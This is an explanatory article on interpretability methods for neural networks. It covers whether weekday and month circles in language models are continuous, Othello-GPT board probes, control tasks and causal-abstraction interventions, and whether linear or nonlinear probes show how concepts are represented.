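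The number helix and the character count appear to be value-coded, because the models calculate with them. The months in a large language model could be value-coded or presence-coded, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* doesn't settle which. If the circle of months is value-coded, the points between two months should also be meaningful, whereas a presence-coded circle needs only the twelve months.

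### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekdays lay at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Their definition of irreducibility doesn't require a continuous circle, but continuity would strengthen their case. If the weekdays are seven exact points, a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution, which makes the circle look more like a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

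Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim argued in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026) that the weekdays are better described as seven separate states. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and reported their main results for Llama. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages to find out whether the stretches between the days represent anything in the model.

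They first measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change to the activation at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier experiments had found that naturally occurring activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. Sensitivity had seven minima along the curve, one at each day of the week. Moving along the curve at a constant speed therefore changed the model's output little near a day and rapidly between days. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

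To test whether the gaps encode the time of day, they used sentences that paired each weekday with 22 clock times. The times shifted the angle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. On an evenly divided circle, 6.3° would correspond to only about three hours. The shifts were in the same direction as those Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8 per cent) of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

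The model doesn't seem to use the small part inside the plane. Gupta and colleagues took prompts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation for the day within the plane, up to halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour never changed by much more than a minute. A move of the same length outside the plane, in the direction that separates early from late, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

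The gaps between days on the curve might instead represent uncertainty about the day, so another test used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved from one day's position straight towards the centre rather than around the curve to the other day. When the days were equally likely, it was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence left no doubt about the day.

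Finally, they examined 32,799 short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. At first, the activations seemed to fill the gaps between days, because the typical spread for one day was 0.65 times the radius of the circle and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the spread to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, without moving them around the circle. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for linear representation if each weekday has its own fixed vector.

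The results on clock times and web text are the most convincing evidence. The sensitivity results are harder to interpret, because nobody has shown that low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. Part of the pattern also comes from the model's scores for weekday names as possible next words, although a weaker pattern remains without them. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern was clear mainly for changes along the curve.

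For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven states over a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues' shifts are real, but they are small and there is no sign that the model uses them to represent time. This doesn't settle the question for other curves. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so they may be especially likely to form clusters. They suggest testing continuous concepts such as colour. Kantamneni and Tegmark report some evidence of continuity for numbers, because numbers left out when fitting the helix also matched its shape.

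### Calendar arithmetic without the circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out what month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than starting at August and going halfway around the circle of months.

Researchers exchanged activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums at layer 18, within the subspaces that hold the answers. When they transferred the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Transferring the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers when transferred, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month.

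The timing also counts against rotation, because the model seems to arrange the answer in a circle only after working it out. The circle for the starting month is present at the word "August" in all layers. The model computes the answer at the end of the prompt, where it is available after layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for it there until layers 22 to 25.

The addition itself uses other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, much like those in the number helix. It depends mostly on 28 MLP neurons at layer 18. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent when Feucht and colleagues switched off these neurons, but only to 86 per cent when they switched off all the other MLP neurons in that layer.

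This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day or month before the model did the addition. Those interventions showed that the model can get the starting point from the circle, but not that it computes the answer by rotating around the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about counting forwards, so other models may do calendar arithmetic differently.

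### Do these shapes count against linearity?

They count against the claim that every concept has a single direction. Engels and colleagues reject that claim but keep the idea that an activation is a sum of separate parts. In their version, the activation for text t is

x(t) = Σ Vᵢ fᵢ(t),

where fᵢ(t) is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the matrix Vᵢ places the list in its own small flat subspace. For weekdays, fᵢ(t) would be a point on the circle. They call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in such a subspace, and nonlinear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. The other curves are similar. The number helix needs at most nine dimensions, and six contain nearly all of the character-count curve. A sparse autoencoder has to cover each curve with several latents, and steering in a straight line can leave the curve, so the difference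 still matters for both.

A linear probe can't always read a concept that lies in a small flat subspace. It can pick out a single day on the circle, just as it can pick out an hour on the clock, but it couldn't pick out country in the puzzle's bullseye, which also lay in a plane.

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) that no pretrained large language model was known to use a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, meaning a quantity that affects the model's output. They counted the circles as multidimensional linear representations, and by that standard the helix and the character-count curve are linear too. A revised version, which cites work from May 2026, keeps the statement. However, Kim reports a possible counterexample in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), a nonlinearly encoded concept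 that affects refusals in two chat models.

The statement is now in dispute, but a single preprint doesn't refute it. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem that if researchers may use any invertible transformation of the activations, however complicated, then under mild conditions they can make a network appear to implement any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. An intervention that works through a flexible nonlinear transformation may therefore reveal more about the transformation than about how the model stores the concept. The evidence for the puzzle's bullseye was stronger in this respect because it also included gradients, which need no probe.

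## If only a nonlinear probe finds a concept, does the model represent it?

If only a nonlinear probe finds a concept, the model may or may not represent it. A linear probe can miss a concept that the model stores and uses, as it did with the puzzle's bullseye. But a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself, so it may succeed even if the model never worked out the concept. The more a probe can compute, the weaker the evidence its success provides about the model. Researchers hoped that interventions would settle the question, but the same problem has arisen with them.

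### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened on square C5 had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

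To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, while MLP probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong.

The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could have computed the board from the moves even if the model hadn't. Li and colleagues checked this by training the same probes on a network with random weights. There the MLP probes got about 26 per cent of squares wrong, hardly better than the linear probes' 27 to 29 per cent. This MLP was too weak to reconstruct the board by itself, so the trained model must have done most of the computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

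A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's "yours". The table shows the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly.

| Probe and labels | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
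| MLP, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

An example with two coordinates shows why the labels matter. The first coordinate is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Black discs then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the colours, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for black and −1 for white. An MLP probe can therefore compute colour from ownership and turn, even if the model never does.

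The 75 per cent fits this explanation. About 53 per cent of the squares were empty, and a linear probe can identify nearly all of those. If it guessed the colour of the remaining squares, it would be right on about 76 per cent of all squares (0.53 + 0.47/2).

Nanda and colleagues also had evidence that the model uses ownership. When they added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Its predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the more complicated method Li and colleagues had used with their nonlinear probe. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Ownership is useful for predicting legal moves because they depend on whose discs are whose, and the rules are otherwise the same for both colours.

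Later work supports the broader claim that such models learn the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model trained on Othello moves and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy at identifying board positions without supervision.

The MLP probe had found real information, and interventions that used it had also worked. The mistake was to infer from this that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model, since black and white seem the natural labels to a person watching the game.

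However, relabelling cannot make every nonlinear finding linear. In the BlueDot puzzle, the later layers responded to the distance from a centre, and no relabelling turns that into a weighted sum. Sometimes the choice of label is a matter of taste. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects, which the model uses to calculate gravity. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

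### Can we measure how much the probe does itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing a probe on labels that the model could not have learned. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might get tag 12 and "run" tag 30, wherever they occur. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag.

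A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech, but it is also much better at memorising, which could easily explain such a small gain. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units made memorising harder and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by randomly switching off some of their units during training, did not reliably help.

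Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, which helps the probe memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels ensure that only the probe can be responsible for the score. Its method scored 74 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite.

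Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

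Would a control task have exposed the problem with Othello-GPT? Probably not. It measures how well a probe memorises, and computing colour from ownership and turn takes no memorising. If a and b are the two coordinates in the example above, two hidden units are enough:

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

This is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. An MLP with 10 hidden units could compute it easily and still do badly on random labels. A probe with high selectivity may therefore have combined two other properties that the representation encodes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

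### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that weakening a probe on purpose is a mistake. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a label T and an activation R, which is how much knowing the activation reduces our uncertainty about the label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

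H(T) is the uncertainty before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards, both in bits. We can't observe H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than it. Therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss.

Suppose half of all texts mention a country, so H(T) is 1 bit. In the one-dimensional example where the texts that mention a country are in the middle, the best linear probe gives every text a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, so it shows only that the activation contains at least zero bits of information about T. A good quadratic probe has a loss near zero, which shows that the activation contains nearly the whole bit. The more accurate probe gives the better estimate, however complicated it is.

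The argument is also a reply to the worry that a probe might "learn the task" instead of reading the answer from the activation. No function of the activation can contain more information about the label than the activation does (a theorem called the data-processing inequality), so a probe can lose information but can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues therefore consider the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

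But the model's layers can't add information about the text either, as Alain and Bengio pointed out. If no two texts produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any concept as the text does. By this measure, even the activations of a network with random weights would usually contain all the information in the text. Othello-GPT's training would then have made information about the board easier to extract without adding any.

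Pimentel and colleagues accept that with perfect probes, researchers could learn only about language, not about the representations. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract information instead, but they don't define ease. The number of layers in the probe is a poor measure of ease, because an MLP with one very wide hidden layer can approximate almost any function.

Their experiments show that a model's activations may hold little grammatical information beyond what the words themselves provide. They compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. Their estimates of information about parts of speech were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In some languages BERT's estimate was lower, which shouldn't happen with perfect probes, so the estimates are rough. For grammatical relations between words,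 where context matters more, BERT's estimates were higher in every language, but by at most 12 per cent.

The most accurate probe is the right choice for testing whether a concept can be recovered from a model's activations. It is a poor test of what the model has computed, because a probe could often recover the concept from the raw text too. To learn that, we need to know how much of the computation the probe did itself and whether the model uses the information.

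### Causal abstraction

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a concept by changing its activations and checking how the output changes. They can describe the result they hope to find as a causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match each step to some part of the network's activations, so that changing that part has the same effect on the answer as changing the step.

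In one task, a network is given four symbols, and the correct answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For "A A B C" the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. A simple algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. If a network follows this algorithm, some part of its activations should hold the result for the first pair.

An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs. We run the network on "A A B C" and on "D E F F", copy the part that supposedly stores whether the first pair matches from the second run into the first, and let the network finish. The algorithm would now have "no" for both pairs, so the network's answer should change to "yes". The share of these interventions that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

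It is hard to know which part to exchange, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this from examples. It applies an invertible map to both activations, exchanges a few of the new coordinates, reverses the map, and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent adjusts the map so that the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Exchanging individual neurons is the special case in which the map changes nothing, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out. If the map is a rotation, the exchanged part is a flat subspace, so the search assumes that the variable is stored linearly. We need a nonlinear map to find a variable stored along a curve.

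### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that an unrestricted invertible map can align almost any network with any algorithm for the task that the network solves. It has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
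- At every layer, each possible answer is reachable from some activation.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the argument is that because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and put the result of one step into a separate coordinate. After the exchange, the reversed map only has to produce an activation from which the later layers give the answer that the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The network therefore passes the test even though it is the map that runs the algorithm.

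Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia language models on indirect object identification, in which a text like "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ann". Their algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and then picks the name. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

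The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment from the start. Linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. In a small network for the task with two pairs of symbols, nonlinear maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy before the network had been trained at all. After training, linear maps worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the results for the pairs, but this difference between layers vanished with nonlinear maps.

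Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a concept that the model stores nonlinearly, but if they allow complicated maps, they may learn nothing about the model even from a perfect score. The same dilemma came up in the older argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues observe that the probing literature never resolved it.

### Restricting the map

The most obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, because a search limited to them can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a language model. The regions it found took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet exchanging them produced the predicted answer in only 1.6 per cent of new cases for one version and 12.5 per cent for the other. Since rotations can fail this badly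 even with so many dimensions, a success with them is some evidence that a model represents the concept. The failure is harder to interpret, because the models may store the carry nonlinearly, spread it over several tokens, or not compute it.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which changes of coordinates are safe if we already know which group of coordinates holds each concept. Any invertible change within a group is safe, even a nonlinear one, and so is reordering coordinates if we keep track of where they went. Every other change breaks at least one possible matching between groups and concepts. Suppose two yes/no concepts have one coordinate each, and we replace the first coordinate with "exactly one of the two is true". This loses no information, but we can no longer set the first concept without checking the second.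 The result gives a principled reason to reject maps that mix concepts, but it doesn't help us find the groups.

Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one coordinate that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on anything. Another coordinate determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the second is negative for singular and positive for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the activation (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1), and both should continue with "is".

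Copying the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence moves the activation from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The model has no rule that female subjects take plural verbs. The intervention makes it appear to have one because the diagonal combines a direction that only distinguishes inputs with a direction that only affects outputs.

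*Parasite Features* also reports false findings of this kind in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. These findings weaken the case for linearity as a safeguard, though linear maps are still much harder to abuse than the eight-layer ones.

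### Complexity and new inputs

Another reply is to vary the map's complexity and report how accuracy changes. If a simple map succeeds on the trained model but fails on a random one, while a complicated map succeeds on both, the simple map's result is more informative. Sutter and colleagues say that their Pythia results incline them towards the linear hypothesis for this reason, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

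Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the map between the two is complicated, because the map lets researchers control the network in the cases they have studied. But they don't think every such claim explains much. A good explanation should let us predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether each pair matches, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, we would conclude that "sameness" was the wrong description of what the child had learned.

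Sutter and colleagues' own results support this approach. Their nonlinear maps worked on new sentences, even in random networks, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test with the same names would have missed the problem. Testing generalisation catches maps that have memorised their examples, but it can't settle every case, since a linear map that joins two unrelated directions might also work on new sentences.

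### Testing a nonlinear finding

Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property in a task: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy bears only on the first. For a concept that only a nonlinear probe can find, the results above suggest the following tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

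1. Train the same probe on the same network with random weights. If it does about as well there, the model's training has not made the concept easier to read. Othello-GPT passed this test clearly.

2. Train the probe on control labels designed around the likeliest shortcut, such as word identity or position. Then make the probe smaller for as long as its accuracy on the real labels holds up. If it passes, we can say that a probe of this size can recover the concept from this layer, but not yet that the model represents it.

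3. Look for simpler concepts that a linear probe can read at the same layer and that together determine the label, as ownership and turn determine colour. If there are any, the nonlinear probe may only be combining them. Interventions on each can show which ones the model uses.

4. Change the activation so that the probe's reading changes, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Use the simplest map that works. Repeat the search on a random network and with a rule that the model can't be following, such as plural verbs for female subjects. If these searches succeed as well, the original success is weak evidence.

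5. Repeat the probe and the intervention on words and combinations that were absent from the training data for both.

6. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the probe or the map, such as attention patterns or the gradients in the BlueDot puzzle. The model's mistakes are useful too. If the model relies on the concept, then in some of the cases where it answers wrongly, the probe's reading should be wrong in a way that explains the answer. A probe that computes the correct label for itself would still be right in those cases.

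## If a linear probe finds a concept, is the concept represented linearly?

A concept that a linear probe finds is not necessarily represented linearly. The probe's success shows that a linear function can recover the concept from activations at that layer, on that kind of data, but it doesn't show that the whole activation is a sum of concept directions.

A linear probe does little computation itself, but the activations it is trained on are nonlinear functions of the network's input. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any concept, including ones the network never learned.

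### Random neurons are enough

In the earlier toy example, a linear probe could read country from x² but not from x. A network that adds x² as a second coordinate makes country linearly readable, because x² is a linear function of (x, x²) but not of x alone.

Nobody has to add the square on purpose. Suppose two neurons with randomly drawn weights compute ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(1 − 2x).

| Position x | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
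|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a country | no | yes | yes | no |
| ReLU(x + 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| ReLU(1 − 2x) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron + 0.6 × second | 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3 |

The weighted sum in the last row is below 2 exactly when the text mentions a country. The neurons themselves are unrelated to countries, and the 0.6 comes from training the probe. Many other random pairs of neurons would fail, but with more neurons the probe has more functions to combine.

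Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result, which follows from older work on random features. If a network computes d random functions of its input, then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear probe can read k concepts with a mean squared error of at most ε, provided that

d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ).

K is a limit on the size of the random functions' values, and R measures how complicated a function of the input each concept is. Any concept in the permitted class equals an average over all possible random functions, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. The proof treats the d random functions as a sample, whose average approximates the full one much as an opinion poll approximates the views of a population. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d per concept. For one concept with K = R = 1, 2,000 functions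 are enough to keep the squared error within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If R is 10, the formula requires 200,000, so it guarantees little for complicated concepts in networks of ordinary size.

Probes often beat chance even on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a BERT model with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis detected responses in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people.) It recommends using a network with random weights as a baseline for every kind of analysis, as Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT. Control tasks instead test how much the probe can memorise.

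### Predicting the activation from the concepts

If a probe is more accurate on a trained network than on a random one, training made the concept easier to read, but this doesn't show how the rest of the activation is structured. Kutluozen and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, which they call a linear world model, the activation is a weighted sum of a chosen set of concepts plus a small remainder. In the other, the concepts are a minor part of a large, nonlinear expansion of the input. A linear probe can succeed in both cases, so they propose three further tests.

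Reverse predictivity uses the concepts to predict the activation. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced it to compare artificial vision networks with the visual cortex of monkeys. Take the activation (x, x²) from the toy example. A probe reads x from it perfectly, so the forward R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts, is 1. A linear model can predict the first coordinate from x, but none of the variance in the second. The coordinates have variances of 2.125 and 3.516, so the reverse R² is 2.125/(2.125 + 3.516), or about 0.38.

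Reverse R² has an upper limit because weighted sums of r concepts span at most r dimensions, so they can't explain more variance than the activations' top r principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a share of this limit.

Spectral concentration measures where the concepts lie by taking the unweighted average, across the top r principal components, of the fraction of each component that the concepts predict linearly. The third test is to train a probe under one condition, such as one visual style, and apply it under another.

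Kutluozen and colleagues ran the tests on a simulation with two hidden numbers. They passed the numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the results to a small ReLU network. When the network had random weights, its forward R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100, but its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2.

They also trained such networks to report the two numbers. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was 0.99 with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 without it. The forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty probably pushed the numbers into the directions with the most variance. The other two tests separated trained networks from random ones less clearly at large widths. For example, spectral concentration in the random network rose to 0.71.

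### Six vision models

To test pretrained models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, in two styles with the same layout. The concepts were the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. The models were three sizes of DINOv3 and one of DINOv2, which learn from unlabelled images; DeiT, which learns from labelled images; and CLIP, which learns from captioned images. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained model, then for the same architecture with random weights.

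| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
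| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Random networks reach at least half the forward R² of pretrained models. The pretrained models stand out much more clearly on reverse R², but the positions still explain only about a fifth of the variance in their activations. The positions are easiest to read from the largest DINOv3 model, yet they explain a smaller share of the variance there than in the other DINOv3 models. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for random networks.

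A high reverse R² does not prove learning either. Raw pixels from the cartoons, shrunk to 32 × 32, gave a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, which is 0.42 of the ceiling and a higher share than any in the table. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, DINOv3 base had a reverse R² of 0.09 when pretrained and 0.61 with random weights. A random network that changes its input little can score well when a few simple properties account for most of the difference between images. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model.

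Low scores are also easy to misread. The activation (x, x²) contains x exactly and traces a curve as x varies, but its reverse R² is only 0.38. Concepts in superposition or along directions with little variance also score low. If an activation is the sum of 100 independent concepts with perpendicular directions and equal variance, it fits the formula for linear representation exactly, but each concept has a reverse R² of only 0.01. For a language model, a low score on a handful of concepts would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model represents them linearly. Kutluozen and colleagues studied only vision models.

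Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, ran a similar reverse test on speech and text models. In the speech model wav2vec2, speech sounds explained more of the variance in the activations than the speaker did, even though probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the sound with 70.3 per cent. After the model was trained to recognise speakers, its top layers were almost entirely about the speaker. Probes could still read sounds from these layers, but the sounds explained a negligible share of the variance.

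### Combinations that nobody expected

A linear probe can also find concepts that the model has no apparent reason to compute. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", each starting with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes could read whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also read, almost perfectly, whether exactly one of these was true (their XOR). A weighted sum of an "Alice" coordinate and a "not" coordinate can't compute the XOR, so the activation must contain more than those two coordinates.

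Marks had set out to show that this did not happen, partly because it should make linear probes fail on new data. Suppose the activation has three coordinates, for concept a, concept b and their XOR, each 1 for true and −1 for false. We train a probe for a on texts in which b is always false. The XOR then always equals a, so the probe gives both coordinates the same weight:

score = a + XOR

When b is true, the XOR is the opposite of a, so the two terms cancel, the score is always zero, and the probe does no better than chance. Yet Marks's probe for whether a statement was true, trained only on Alice's statements, worked well on Bob's.

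The best explanation is that the XOR accounts for less of the activation's variance than the basic concepts do. If its coordinate is 0.3 or −0.3 instead, training gives it 0.3 times the weight of a. The score for a true a is then 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 when b is false and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when b is true, so the probe still works. Marks's data fit this account. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

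Why the model represents the XOR is less clear. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but scored no higher than 75 per cent on the XOR. A probe can reach that score by detecting "Alice or not", which differs from the XOR in only one of the four combinations. This is evidence against random expansion, an obvious candidate. One reply to the post suggested that the model computes each concept slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the attention heads that copy them compete. A small but systematic difference would be enough for a probe to detect the XOR. Another reply suggested that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

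*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) supports a version of the random explanation. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 yes/no inputs, with three active at a time. The output weights followed a similar pattern when the first layer was frozen at random values. Newgas concludes that if few concepts are active and their directions are random enough, a weighted sum can approximate any Boolean function of them. XOR needs larger weights than a basic concept, so penalizing large weights when training a probe usually favors the basic concept. The approximation gets noisier as more concepts become active, which may be why Marks's shuffled model did not show the effect.

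The finding does not always replicate. One commenter tried another model and got at most 75 per cent accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews. Another commenter tried Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, and got more than 75 per cent only at the last layer and at one point in training.

The practical remedy is to vary an apparently irrelevant concept in the training data, or to change it between training and testing, for example by training the probe on Alice's statements and testing it on Bob's. Marks's truth probe still worked when the speaker changed, but it did less well on negated statements after training on plain ones. Nobody can vary every concept that a model might combine with the target, so a probe that works after one change may still fail after another.

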